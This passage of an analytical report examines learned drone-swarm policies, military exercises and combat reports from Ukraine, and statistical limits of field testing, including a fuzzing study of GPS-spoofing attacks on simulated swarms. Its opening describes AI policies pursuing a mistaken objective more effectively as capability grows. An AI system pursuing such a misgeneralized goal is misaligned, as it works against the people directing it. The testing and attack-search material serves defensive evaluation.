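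Better flying could worsen the results when a swarm has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a policy plans ahead, a more accurate model of the world reduces incompetent behaviour but also helps the policy achieve a mistaken objective. A swarm that wrongly pursues the decoy transmitters will reach them more often if it learns to fly through jamming. Retraining with the right targets may not completely remove the fault. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, and the agents still preferred features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them.

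## What military exercises and the war in Ukraine show

Exercises and combat expose drones to heat, hills, jamming and determined opponents at once, which no laboratory test does. But most of the military drones described here fly alone or under close human direction, and any neural network they carry usually recognizes targets or landmarks. To judge what a success or failure means for learned swarm policies, readers therefore need to know which part of the system used learning, who chose the targets and who reported the result.

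### The US Army's exercise at Fort Irwin

In July 2026, the US Army spent ten days testing drones and other new equipment at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Soldiers chose the targets. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly home after losing their radio link. Swarm software let one operator fly three drones at once, but it is unclear whether any of that coordination was learned. The results come mainly from soldiers who spoke to reporters.

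Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* describes a mock war between troops from five countries and a US regiment that specializes in playing the enemy and could choose its own moves. The Wall Street Journal published a critical account in October, which several foreign outlets retold. According to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, the regiment played the Chinese army, and some of the new drones and communication systems did not work as expected.

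The most widespread problem was heat. The Journal reported that temperatures approached 43 degrees Celsius and that a drone made by Anduril, a US defence company, overheated and had to land. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, quotes Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone. He said it overheated if it stayed in the air too long while searching for targets, so he had to keep it moving. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures.

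A learned search policy could have a worse version of the same problem. The six searchers in the earlier example receive no temperature readings, so training could not teach them to keep moving on a hot day. If hovering gave their cameras a better view, the searchers would learn to hover, and all six might overheat at about the same time.

The heat also drained batteries, and some would not recharge. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site that retold the Journal's article, reports that soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save charge and avoid losing aircraft. Halving flight time can cut search time by more than half, because the trip to and from the search area takes just as long. For example, a drone that can fly for 30 minutes and needs five minutes each way has 20 minutes to search. If it may fly for only 15 minutes, it has five. A policy that learned to divide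 an area among drones with 20 minutes of search time each would then leave most of the area unsearched.

DefenseScoop gives a different reason for the short flights. The drones shared the airspace with other aircraft and could fly only at limited times, so soldiers chose to make more flights over shorter distances. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but the distance he flew reflects the rules of the exercise as well as the drone's abilities.

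Wind and hills caused the next set of failures. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), another retelling of the Journal's account, describes gusts that carried drones away and mountain peaks that cut their radio links. Simple geometry explains why the hills mattered so much. If a ridge rises H metres above the operator's antenna at a distance a, a drone that is a further distance b beyond it has a clear line to the antenna only above the height

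H · (a + b) / a

If a 100-metre ridge stands one kilometre from the antenna, a drone one kilometre beyond the ridge has to fly at least 200 metres above the antenna to keep contact. If the operator is only 500 metres from the ridge, the drone has to fly at least 300 metres above the antenna. Scouts hide behind ridges to stay out of sight, which makes it harder to keep contact with the drone. Specialist Christopher Frank, a scout, told DefenseScoop that his team sometimes moved the antenna uphill to restore the link, although this could reveal their position.

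Height also helped against jamming. When the mock enemy's jammers disturbed the video, soldiers flew their drones higher until the picture recovered. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a larger uncrewed aircraft, the Shadow, kept its connection during an attempt to disrupt its frequencies. Neither account gives the jammers' power or distance, so these cases show little more than that some links survived some jamming.

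The failures at Fort Irwin were thus mainly failures of hardware and radio. Minval's article reports that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI did not assist their operators, so the failures do not support its opening claim that American AI systems proved incapable of fighting. The drones had some success. One platoon leader told DefenseScoop that when the platoon was down to a single armoured vehicle in the mock battle, its soldiers used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing themselves.

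Even the causes of the hardware failures are hard to determine. The Army kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. A spokesperson for Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, told DefenseScoop that operators had received very little training, and disputed one soldier's report of a 30-second delay. The company has an interest in blaming the operators, but the point about training is reasonable, because a soldier who has used a drone for only a few days will make mistakes that look like equipment faults.

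Getting enough drones into the air is another difficulty for swarms. At an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin, in September 2025, a battalion-level commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once and got four, according to DroneXL (2026). A coordination policy trained with 42 drones would have started that mission with more than 90 percent of its team missing, a far larger share than most simulation tests of lost teammates remove.

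Sky News Arabia reports that Ukrainian drone operators put an American armoured brigade out of action in a simulated battle in Germany earlier in 2026. The result reflects what experienced people can do with drones, and it suggests that a swarm policy trained against a peacetime army's idea of an enemy could face much better opponents.

### A flight around unknown transmitters

The US companies L3Harris and Shield AI tested software for route planning, the layer that decides where aircraft go. L3Harris (2026) announced in July that several uncrewed aircraft on a real test range had detected and analysed unknown electromagnetic threats, meaning hostile transmitters such as radars or jammers. No human chose the aircraft's new routes, and the companies reported the result themselves.

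An aircraft detected a transmitter and identified the kind of signal it was sending. The aircraft then shared this information through DiSCO, L3Harris's system for tracking activity across radio frequencies. Finally, Shield AI's Hivemind software, running on one of the aircraft, directed those that followed through a safe zone.

This goes beyond Lourenço and Grilo's simulations, in which the policy received the jammer's position as an input, because here the aircraft had to find the threat first. But the following aircraft could change course only if the warning reached them over a data link, and a jammer that blocked the link would stop the warning. The announcement does not describe a test under those conditions.

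The flight also does not show that a learned policy works in the air, because Hivemind may not use one. L3Harris calls it "mission-autonomy software", which could mean a trained network, a conventional route planner that treats the area around each transmitter as an obstacle, or a mix of the two. The company does not say how many aircraft, transmitters or attempts there were.

A simulated version of the same test had taken place in February. L3Harris (2026) described the simulated environment as replicating real-world conditions and announced plans to fly with actual transmitters later in the year. Comparing the success rates of the two tests would measure the sim-to-real gap, but the companies published neither rate.

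### The Swedish strike test

In the Swedish test, the learned part was target recognition. Humans set the mission's limits, and the software chose which target to attack within those limits. The news reports rely largely on material from Scaleout, the company that supplied the software.

In a January 2026 demonstration described in Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a single drone searched an area for about 200 seconds, estimated the positions of the targets it found, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication, though a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. With a map, a person can decide in advance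 where to look, which is one of the harder decisions for a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how its system works, in connection with a flight at minus 18 degrees that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. A neural network finds vehicles in the camera image and classifies them. Ordinary formulas do most of the rest. The drone estimates its distance to a vehicle from the vehicle's known size:

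distance = f · H / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the real height of that type of vehicle and h is its height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a truck 3 metres high that appears 30 pixels high is 100 metres away.

Each estimate was off by 0.5 to 5 percent, so the software averaged many of them, giving more weight to detections in which the network was more confident. Scaleout reports that the averaged positions were within 1 to 2 metres of the true ones. A weighted formula then ranked the targets. The drone steered using a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that corrects an error according to its current size, accumulated total and rate of change. If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and searched again.

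A mistake by the learned part can still cause errors in the hand-written parts. If the network mistakes a van 2 metres high for the 3-metre truck, the software will misjudge the van's distance. At 67 metres, the van appears 30 pixels high, as the truck does at 100 metres, so the software places the van 100 metres away. Averaging over several images does not help if the network makes the same mistake in each, because every distance is then too large by half. The ranking formula also receives the wrong type of vehicle and may put the van at the top of the list.

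Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged" its recognition networks but gives no detection rate. It also lists GPS drift as a source of error, which suggests the drone was still receiving satellite positions. If so, the flight is evidence of how the drone performs without an operator or a data link, but not of how it performs when GPS is denied.

The company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, warns in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. His remedy is to retrain the recognition network on images from the field and send out several new versions a day. That suits recognition, because a person can label a new type of camouflage in a photograph. It would be harder for coordination, because the training data would have to show what the whole group of drones should have done.

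Scaleout describes coordination between several drones as the next step. The system passes its list of detections to other drones when a radio link is available and stores updates when it isn't. But the flight used only one drone, so it did not test how several would divide an area if their lists were out of date.

### Tests with several drones

Another test of a group of drones is the closest known case to a learned swarm policy in a military setting. In 2024, Airbus and the German company Quantum Systems announced that they had finished testing a mixed swarm for the German armed forces. *Airbus and German Drone Developer Successfully Test AI-Driven Swarm Technology* (McNabb, 2024) reports that the developers used deep reinforcement learning to train the software that coordinated the swarm. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) describes a British test,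 and Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* describes an American one.

| Test | Drones | Part that used learning | Who chose the targets | Origin of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, completed 2024 | Two types from Quantum Systems and two further Airbus drones | Coordination | A reconnaissance test, with no strikes reported | The manufacturers |
| Wales, 2026 | Eight quadcopters, two of them scouting ahead | Described only as AI | The drones found targets and a human approved the strike | The Telegraph |
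| Florida, January 2026 | Three strike drones | Unspecified | One operator commanded all three | Auterion, the software's maker |

In the German test, some of the drones carried out joint reconnaissance without satellite navigation. This is evidence that a system with learned coordination can operate without it, which few of the laboratory flights could provide because most of them used motion capture. However, the drones may have found their positions with cameras and conventional software. If so, the navigation system handled the loss of satellite signals, and the coordination policy faced no unusual inputs.

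The companies also say that the coordination software keeps a mission going when radio links suffer interference or a drone fails completely, which are the conditions that matter most for a swarm in war. But this statement describes the software's purpose, and the report does not give the number of flights or lost drones, or compare the software with hand-written rules. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the learned policy performed as well in the air as in training.

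In the Florida test, three drones destroyed three targets. Drones with a 37 percent chance of success each would destroy all three about one time in 20. The targets were on a range, where nobody was trying to shoot the drones down.

Recognition software for intercepting other drones seems to be at an earlier stage. In July 2026, the US military tested the Bumblebee, an interceptor meant to find and ram small drones by itself, at Fort Benning in Georgia. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* cites operators and Army officials who say the software is improving but not yet ready for production.

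### Swarms in Ukraine

Swarm software has begun to be used in combat in Ukraine on a small scale, according to its supplier, Swarmer. The company, founded in Ukraine and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2026, makes software that coordinates the drones, while humans choose the targets. *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (blue News, 2026), which carries AFP reporting, quotes Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, as saying that the software has been in combat since April 2024.

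Fink describes two ways of using the software. In both, it first sends several drones into an area by itself. Then either pilots take over and carry out the attacks by hand, or operators select the targets and the drones attack them without further control. He says his company does not trust the technology to judge whether a target is worth attacking, and wants people to keep making that decision.

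Fink gives the group size only as "several." Coordinating twenty drones is very different from coordinating three, and the larger simulated teams in *LEARN* had far fewer runs without a collision. Fink also doesn't say whether the drones coordinate by hand-written rules or a learned policy. If operators assign the areas and each drone follows a planned route, the drones don't need a learned policy.

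Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms are "currently in the test phase" and that much about them is secret. Andriy Lebedenko, the deputy commander of Ukraine's armed forces, said that such projects exist but are not yet large-scale. Both statements are compatible with Fink's account, since a few units can use a system in combat for two years while the armed forces as a whole still regard it as experimental. Fink has an interest in stressing the use of swarms and Tsvok may have reasons to understate it, so actual use could be less than Fink suggests or more than Tsvok does.

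Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian drone autonomy company Fourth Law, calls swarms "completely overrated". He thinks they attract attention because they make a good science fiction story. He sees swarming as only one feature of a more important development, autonomy that can be added cheaply to huge numbers of weapons. His company sells that kind of autonomy, so he is no more neutral than Fink. But the way drones have adapted to jamming gives his argument some support.

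When an enemy jams the radio, the easiest response is to let each drone finish its mission alone. A drone with a recognition network on a small onboard computer can do this without messages from an operator or another drone. To coordinate, drones need either a link, which the enemy is trying to cut, or the ability to work out what their teammates are doing by observing them. Armies facing intense jamming therefore have reason to invest in individual autonomy first, even though jamming also makes swarms that can cope with lost links more valuable.

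### A Russian drone that chose its own target

The best-documented recent case of autonomy in individual drones is a Russian strike. Target recognition was the learned part of the system, and a neural network probably made the final choice of target. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who are on one side of the war but were able to examine the wreckage.

On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that it crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, human operators had sent the drone to the area, where it chose its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks.

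Investigators based this conclusion on several drones from the region, in which they found commercial Nvidia minicomputers but no communication antennas. The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot steered the drone to the end, because a pilot would need a video link. They are weaker evidence of what the drone was aiming at. The investigators used the location and what the software had learned to recognize to infer that the target was the propane tanks.

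If the drone was aiming for the tanks and hit a wall, the deaths would be the result of a capability failure rather than of an AI pursuing the wrong goal, because the tanks were the target its designers intended. If it mistook something on the wall for a tank, the recognition network was at fault. Telling which explanation is right would require the drone's camera images from its last few seconds.

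Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's recognition software was unencrypted and its code still readable. An enemy with a copy of a swarm's neural network could train opponents against it, as researchers did with Go programs. The readable code shows that a side at war cannot count on keeping such a copy from the enemy, although encryption would have made the drone's software harder to use.

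This strike is evidence that learned recognition has reached the battlefield, but it provides almost no evidence about learned coordination, because a drone without an antenna cannot exchange radio messages with other drones. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian rules, by contrast, currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

### What machine guidance adds, and how to count hits

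Ukrainian drones mostly use machine learning for recognition and navigation, and an operator still takes part. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, experts describe the usual sequence. The operator guides a drone to the target area. If jamming then cuts the link, software compares the camera's images with stored pictures of vehicles or buildings and steers the drone onto a match.

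Iryna Terekh, the chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, says its drones compare the view below with a map to correct the last part of the flight. She does not think this greatly changes how people use drones, and believes a human should make the final decision. One expert argues for keeping the operator because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

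Another expert in the same report suggests that, in a certain sense, electronic warfare cannot confuse a drone with AI. This is true of radio jamming, since the drone no longer needs a radio link. But smoke, snow and painted decoys can still mislead the network that interprets its camera images, and an enemy who can no longer rely on jamming has a reason to try smoke and decoys.

Comparing how often drones hit their targets with and without machine guidance is the obvious way to measure its benefit, but neither Terekh nor Fink gave a hit rate. A hit rate would also be hard to interpret without knowing which flights counted as attempts.

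Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit launches 100 piloted drones and 100 machine-guided ones, and loses 40 of each to gunfire, wind and flat batteries before the final approach. Jamming then cuts off the video from 30 of the 60 remaining piloted drones. Of the other 30, 24 hit their targets. All 60 remaining machine-guided drones continue without video, and 42 hit.

| Way of counting | Piloted drones | Machine-guided drones |
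|---|---|---|
| Hits per drone launched | 24% | 42% |
| Hits per drone that reached the final approach | 40% | 70% |
| Hits per final approach with working guidance | 80% | 70% |

All three rows describe the same 200 flights. A company that sells machine guidance could report 70 percent for its own drones and 24 percent for the piloted ones, which would exaggerate the difference. A sceptic could report the last row, in which human pilots do better. The first row is usually the relevant one for a commander deciding what to buy.

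Units also choose when to use machine guidance. Its hit rate will look too low if they save it for heavily jammed areas, and too high if they use it mainly against tanks in open fields, which are easy to recognize. None of these figures would measure coordination, because they count each drone as a separate attempt.

### Western drones that disappointed at the front

Anduril's Altius, a drone that circles an area before attacking, is the clearest case of a Western system falling short of expectations in Ukraine. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* relays complaints from front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, that the drones crashed and missed their targets. Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. It is unclear which layers of the Altius used learning.

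These complaints come from users, who have less reason than a manufacturer to exaggerate success. But reports that drones "crashed" or "missed" do not identify a cause. Jammed satellite navigation could produce both failures, as could faulty motors or poorly trained operators. Of these, only jamming would be evidence about the kind of distribution shift that interests designers of learned policies. If the drone relied on satellite positions and conventional guidance, its failure is not evidence about neural networks.

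Hürriyet Daily News reports that two years later, at Fort Irwin, a drone from the same family, the Altius-600, searched for potential targets before operators directed it to one. The setting and opponent were different, so the flight doesn't refute the soldiers' complaints or show that Anduril fixed the problem.

TechCrunch also cites the Journal's report that more than a dozen drone boats failed during a US Navy exercise off California, where sailors warned of a risk to life. This looks more like the shared failure that theory predicts for swarms than anything in the reports on aircraft. So many independent failures in one exercise would be very unlikely, which suggests a common cause. It could be a network error, a bad software update or an operator's command to the whole group. The boats may not have been running a learned policy.

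### How fast conditions change

Senior officers at Fort Irwin said drone technology and tactics were changing almost daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News. They were giving an impression of the whole field, not measuring how long it takes to counter a new jamming method. Most of those changes would not affect a particular swarm. For example, a new fuse on an interceptor need not change how drones should move.

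Countermeasures that need new aircraft or weapons can take years, much longer than a change of radio frequency, which may take an afternoon. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a military expert interviewed by UNN, says Ukraine still lacks a full defence against Russia's jet-powered drones and should have begun preparing in January 2024, more than two and a half years before the interview.

Published development times give a rough idea of what a new swarm system has to keep up with. The British companies took four months to build their swarm of eight, and L3Harris and Shield AI took about five months to go from a simulated test to a flight. Suppose enemy changes that matter to a policy arrive at random, at an average rate of r per month. The chance that none arrives during a development period of T months is

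e^(−rT)

If important changes occur every six months on average, a system that takes five months to develop has a 43 percent chance of facing the conditions it was designed for. If they occur every month on average, the chance is below 1 percent. The true rate of change is unknown and probably differs between recognition, navigation and coordination.

Updating an existing policy should take less time than building a new system, although each new version still needs testing. An update sent to every drone at once could also make them all fail in the same way.

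### How far this record reaches

Reports of military tests and combat are not a fair sample, which limits what they show about learned swarm policies. Companies decide which tests to announce, and this can make an announced success almost uninformative. Suppose a company runs five independent tests and announces a success if it gets at least one. A system that works 90 percent of the time will almost always produce one, but a system that works 30 percent of the time still has an 83 percent chance. The announcement is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the better system.

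Reports from users have the opposite bias. Soldiers and journalists remember the drone that had to land in the heat better than the ten that flew normally. Investigators can examine a drone only if enough of it survives, so they learn less about attacks that left little wreckage. Armies also have good reasons to hide both swarms that work well and swarms that the enemy has learned to defeat.

These biases matter less for showing that a failure is possible, such as a ridge cutting a radio link or a drone overheating. Any swarm can have such problems, because drones flown by a learned policy use the same batteries and radios as drones flown by people. Designers can add these failures to a simulator now.

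The evidence is much weaker on whether coordination learned in simulation works in war. Among the systems described here, only the German one has a coordination layer that its makers say they trained by reinforcement learning, and it flew at a test site. The case for combat use is strongest for Swarmer's software, but its coordination may not be learned. The Russian and Swedish drones used learned recognition but flew alone, so their results don't show whether a group of drones with a learned policy would keep working together under jamming.

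*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. If those decisions include how groups of drones divide their work, the war will begin to produce direct evidence on learned swarm policies, though much of it may stay secret for years.

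## Whether field testing can cover the conditions of a real war

Armies test swarm policies on ranges before using them in war. According to one argument, such testing can never be enough, because showing that failures are rare takes hundreds of missions, conditions can combine in more than a million ways, and the enemy changes the conditions while the tests are still going on.

### How many missions it takes to show that failures are rare

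Suppose a swarm fails in a fraction p of its missions, and each mission is independent of the others. The chance of flying n missions without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who have flown n clean missions want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

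p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, testers who see no failures in 300 missions can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. They can still be wrong, because a swarm that fails in 1 percent of missions has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 in a row. If there is one failure, testers need 473 missions to reach the same conclusion, and if there are two, they need 628.

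The trials in this calculation have to be swarm missions, not flights by individual drones. A supplier could collect 300 drone flights without a failure in 15 missions with 20 drones each. If the drones failed independently, that record would support a failure rate below 1 percent per drone flight. But a failure shared across the swarm has had only 15 chances to occur, so the record is compatible with such a failure in as many as 18 percent of missions.

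Missions may not be independent either. Ten missions flown on the same day share the weather and probably the position of the test jammer. If a failure depends on the weather, 300 missions over 30 days provide only about 30 separate weather samples, and the upper limit rises to about 10 percent.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If a fraction q of wartime missions involves something that the tests left out, the failure rate in the war is

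(1 − q) · (rate in tested conditions) + q · (rate in the new conditions)

If 20 percent of wartime missions take place in untested conditions (q = 0.2), the failure rate in tested conditions is 1 percent, and nothing is known about the failure rate in the untested ones, the overall wartime failure rate could be as high as 20.8 percent. Testing a condition only a few times still leaves its failure rate very uncertain. If 6 of the 300 missions completed without a failure involved jamming, the failure rate under jamming could still be as high as 39 percent.

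The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security, defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those a system was not intended for. The rule of three measures only reliability.

### Why the conditions multiply

A short list of factors for a swarm test might include the number of drones, wind, temperature, light, terrain, radio jamming, satellite reception, losses on the way, the target's behaviour and the enemy's weapons. If testers give each of these ten factors four levels, such as normal, weak, jammed and spoofed for satellite reception, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Testing each combination once would take about 287 years at ten missions a day.

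Software engineers face the same problem and often solve it with *pairwise testing*. They choose a small set of tests in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight possible conditions, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Satellite signal | Light | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Day | Calm |
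| 2 | Normal | Night | Strong |
| 3 | Jammed | Day | Strong |
| 4 | Jammed | Night | Calm |

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each mission covers 45 of them, one per pair, so at least 16 missions are necessary. In practice it takes about 25 to 30 missions, or three days of flying, because some missions repeat combinations that earlier ones covered. Testing every combination of all ten factors would take 287 years.

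The method relies on most failures being triggered by only a few factors. Some evidence from ordinary software supports this. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that one or two factors triggered most of the failures they examined, and that none required more than six. They did not study neural networks, whose errors may depend on many inputs at once.

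The four tests in the table would miss a failure that requires jamming, darkness and strong wind together. A drone that loses its satellite signal by day can navigate by camera, and on a calm night it may drift slowly enough to finish its mission. On a windy night, it cannot navigate by camera, and the wind could blow it far off course. With ten factors, 30 missions can include at most 47 percent of the possible three-way combinations and at most 3 percent of the five-way combinations.

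Pairwise testing is also poor at catching intermittent failures. In a set of 30 missions, each pair of levels appears about twice. If a certain pair makes the swarm fail in 20 percent of missions, there is a 64 percent chance that both missions will succeed. Testers with 300 missions could fly each of the 30 conditions ten times, but ten clean missions in one condition are still consistent with a failure rate of 26 percent.

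The table also doesn't record when jamming began, only whether there was any. A swarm that copes with jamming in open country may break up if the jamming starts as the drones cross a ridge. Testers can add timing as another factor, but this multiplies the number of conditions again.

The second step of the argument is therefore weaker than the number 1,048,576 makes it seem. Testers can find most simple failures in a few weeks, but they can't rule out failures that happen only when several things go wrong together.

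### When the enemy changes the conditions during testing

At ten missions a day, 300 missions take 30 days. If the enemy makes changes that affect the policy's performance at random times, once a month on average, the chance that none occurs during the tests is only 37 percent. If the changes come every six months on average, the chance is 85 percent. Results about jamming will probably go out of date long before results about overheating motors, because armies change radio frequencies much faster than they change weapons.

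An enemy who looks for weak points makes the sample misleading even if nothing else changes. Suppose a swarm always fails in one particular situation, which occurs by chance in one mission out of 1,000. A random sample of 300 missions has a 74 percent chance of not including that situation. In that case, the testers would report a failure rate below 1 percent, which would be correct for missions with conditions drawn at random. But if the enemy finds the weakness and can create that situation in half of all missions, the failure rate rises to at least 50 percent.

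Running more random missions is inefficient, since testers would need about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of meeting this situation at least once. They do better if they search for failures as an enemy would.

### Automated search for failures

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) presents SwarmFuzz, a pair of programs that search for ways to make a simulated swarm crash. They use *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs and watching for failures.

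The swarms followed hand-written rules, not learned policies. Each drone combined several velocities: one towards its destination, others away from obstacles and nearby drones, and others towards distant teammates to keep the formation together.

The simulated attacker spoofs the satellite signal of a single drone, shifting its computed position 5 or 10 metres to one side. The drone broadcasts this false position, and a neighbour changes course to keep formation and hits an obstacle or another drone. The drone that crashes has a good satellite signal, so anyone examining the wreck would have trouble tracing the cause.

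The newer of the two programs, SwarmFuzzBinary, first flies the mission without an attack and records which side of an obstacle the neighbour passes on. Then it spoofs the first drone for the whole mission. If the neighbour now passes on the other side, some shorter attack should send it straight into the obstacle. The program tries half the duration, keeps the half of the range in which the side changes, and repeats. For a 120-second mission, seven halvings narrow the range to about a second.

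Yao and colleagues ran 100 simulated missions in each setting and counted those in which the program found a successful attack. Most successful attacks caused a collision, but an attack also counted if it stopped a drone from making progress. The first set of rules was designed for flying in formation to a destination, and the second for exploring an area with 14 obstacles.

| Rules and size of the false offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
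|---|---|---|---|
| Formation flight, 5 metres | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Formation flight, 10 metres | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Exploration, 5 metres | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Exploration, 10 metres | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Without an attack, none of the missions had a collision. Testers who had flown only the 100 ordinary missions with five drones in formation would have concluded that the failure rate was below 3 percent. The search found attacks with a 10-metre offset that caused collisions in 49 of those 100 missions. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because their drones flew closer together.

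In the same setting, the older program, SwarmFuzzGraph, which guides its search, also succeeded in 49 percent of missions, while choosing drones and attack times at random succeeded in 8 percent. The guided search needed about 7 simulated flights on average, and the random search needed almost 20.

A search that finds no successful attacks is weak evidence of safety. SwarmFuzzGraph found none against the exploration rules, and designers who relied on it would have declared the rules resistant. But SwarmFuzzBinary found successful attacks against the same rules in 61 to 100 percent of missions.

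These rates do not predict how often a real attack would succeed, because the simulated attacker knew the drones' route, the obstacle's position and the swarm's rules, and the simulator had no wind. The study also did not test a learned swarm policy. Designers could try SwarmFuzzBinary on a neural network, since it only requires running the swarm and observing where the drones go. It might work less well there, because the halving method assumes that a slightly longer attack moves the neighbour slightly further. A network could instead switch abruptly from one side of an obstacle to the other, with no collision in between.

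Automated search still seems the best available way to deal with the many possible combinations of conditions, because it concentrates tests where failures are likely. Testers then have to try to reproduce the failures it finds with real drones to check that they are genuine.

### Ranges with real jamming

Range tests involve real radios, receivers and weather, which a simulator may model inaccurately. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, held a four-day trial near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. Five companies brought drones and radios, and the organizers tried to jam their navigation and control links. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory.

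At first, the drones had trouble following their routes and tracking targets. Jamming caused some of these problems and immature technology others, but several companies had made progress by the end of the trial. The organizers had wanted to find out whether engineers could diagnose a failure and return the next day with a better version. The trial is therefore good evidence that field tests reveal problems quickly. However, it produced no failure rate, and Albon does not say whether any of the systems used learned coordination.

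Access to suitable ranges is a serious obstacle to field testing. A jammer strong enough to test a drone can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones, so organizers need permission. The Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission each have their own approval rules for tests that interfere with GPS or communications. The Defense Innovation Unit set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, to find ways to overcome such obstacles. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska trial, wants engineers to test in the field alongside soldiers "all the time".

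In a memorandum, the White House ordered a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the range would have airspace and jammers or only computers.

Even a good test range has a fixed landscape and a limited set of jammers. Designers who test there repeatedly may overfit their policy to the range, much as a policy can overfit to its simulator. Keeping one site and a few jamming methods secret from them until the final test would reduce this problem.

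### Opposing teams and combat recordings

A human opposing team can invent tactics that no simulator contains, as the marines did when they approached a detection system under a cardboard box. The organizers should let the team watch the swarm fly, apply what it learns on later days, and choose its own methods, because a team that has to follow a script tests only the tactics the script's author thought of.

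The time and equipment the team needed to defeat the swarm are a more useful measure than a failure rate, which the test can't provide because the team deliberately repeats whatever works. If three people with a cheap transmitter defeat the swarm in two days, an enemy probably will too. If a well-equipped team fails for a month, that is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how good the team was. Safety rules also limit the team, which cannot shoot freely over an occupied range or jam the frequencies that nearby airports use.

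Recordings from a real war contain tactics that an exercise might not reproduce. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of video from Ukraine to train AI for targeting and drone swarms. That is far more footage than a test programme is likely to produce.

This footage should be most useful for recognizing targets, because it contains real vehicles in real mud, smoke and camouflage. It is less useful for coordination, because video from one piloted drone does not record what its teammates observed. When jamming cuts the video link, the recording on the ground also stops, so even a large archive may contain few examples of what happens next, which is the data designers most need. Logs stored on board would fill that gap, but only if somebody recovers the drone.

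The recordings are also less varied than the number of hours suggests. Ten thousand images of the same tank from one flight are closer to one sample than to ten thousand. Designers therefore need to test on whole flights, and preferably whole months, that they kept out of training. A policy trained on recordings up to March and tested on recordings from June would face some of the change it will meet in use.

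### Updates between missions

If tests cannot anticipate the enemy's next tactic, designers can try to respond to it quickly. They collect logs after each mission, add the new conditions to the simulator, retrain the policy and send it back to the drones. Two expert reports recommend a similar approach to testing. In *Building Trust through Testing* (2020), Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz argue that the Pentagon's testing process does not suit machine learning and that testing has to continue throughout a system's life. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 report on testing AI for the Air Force.

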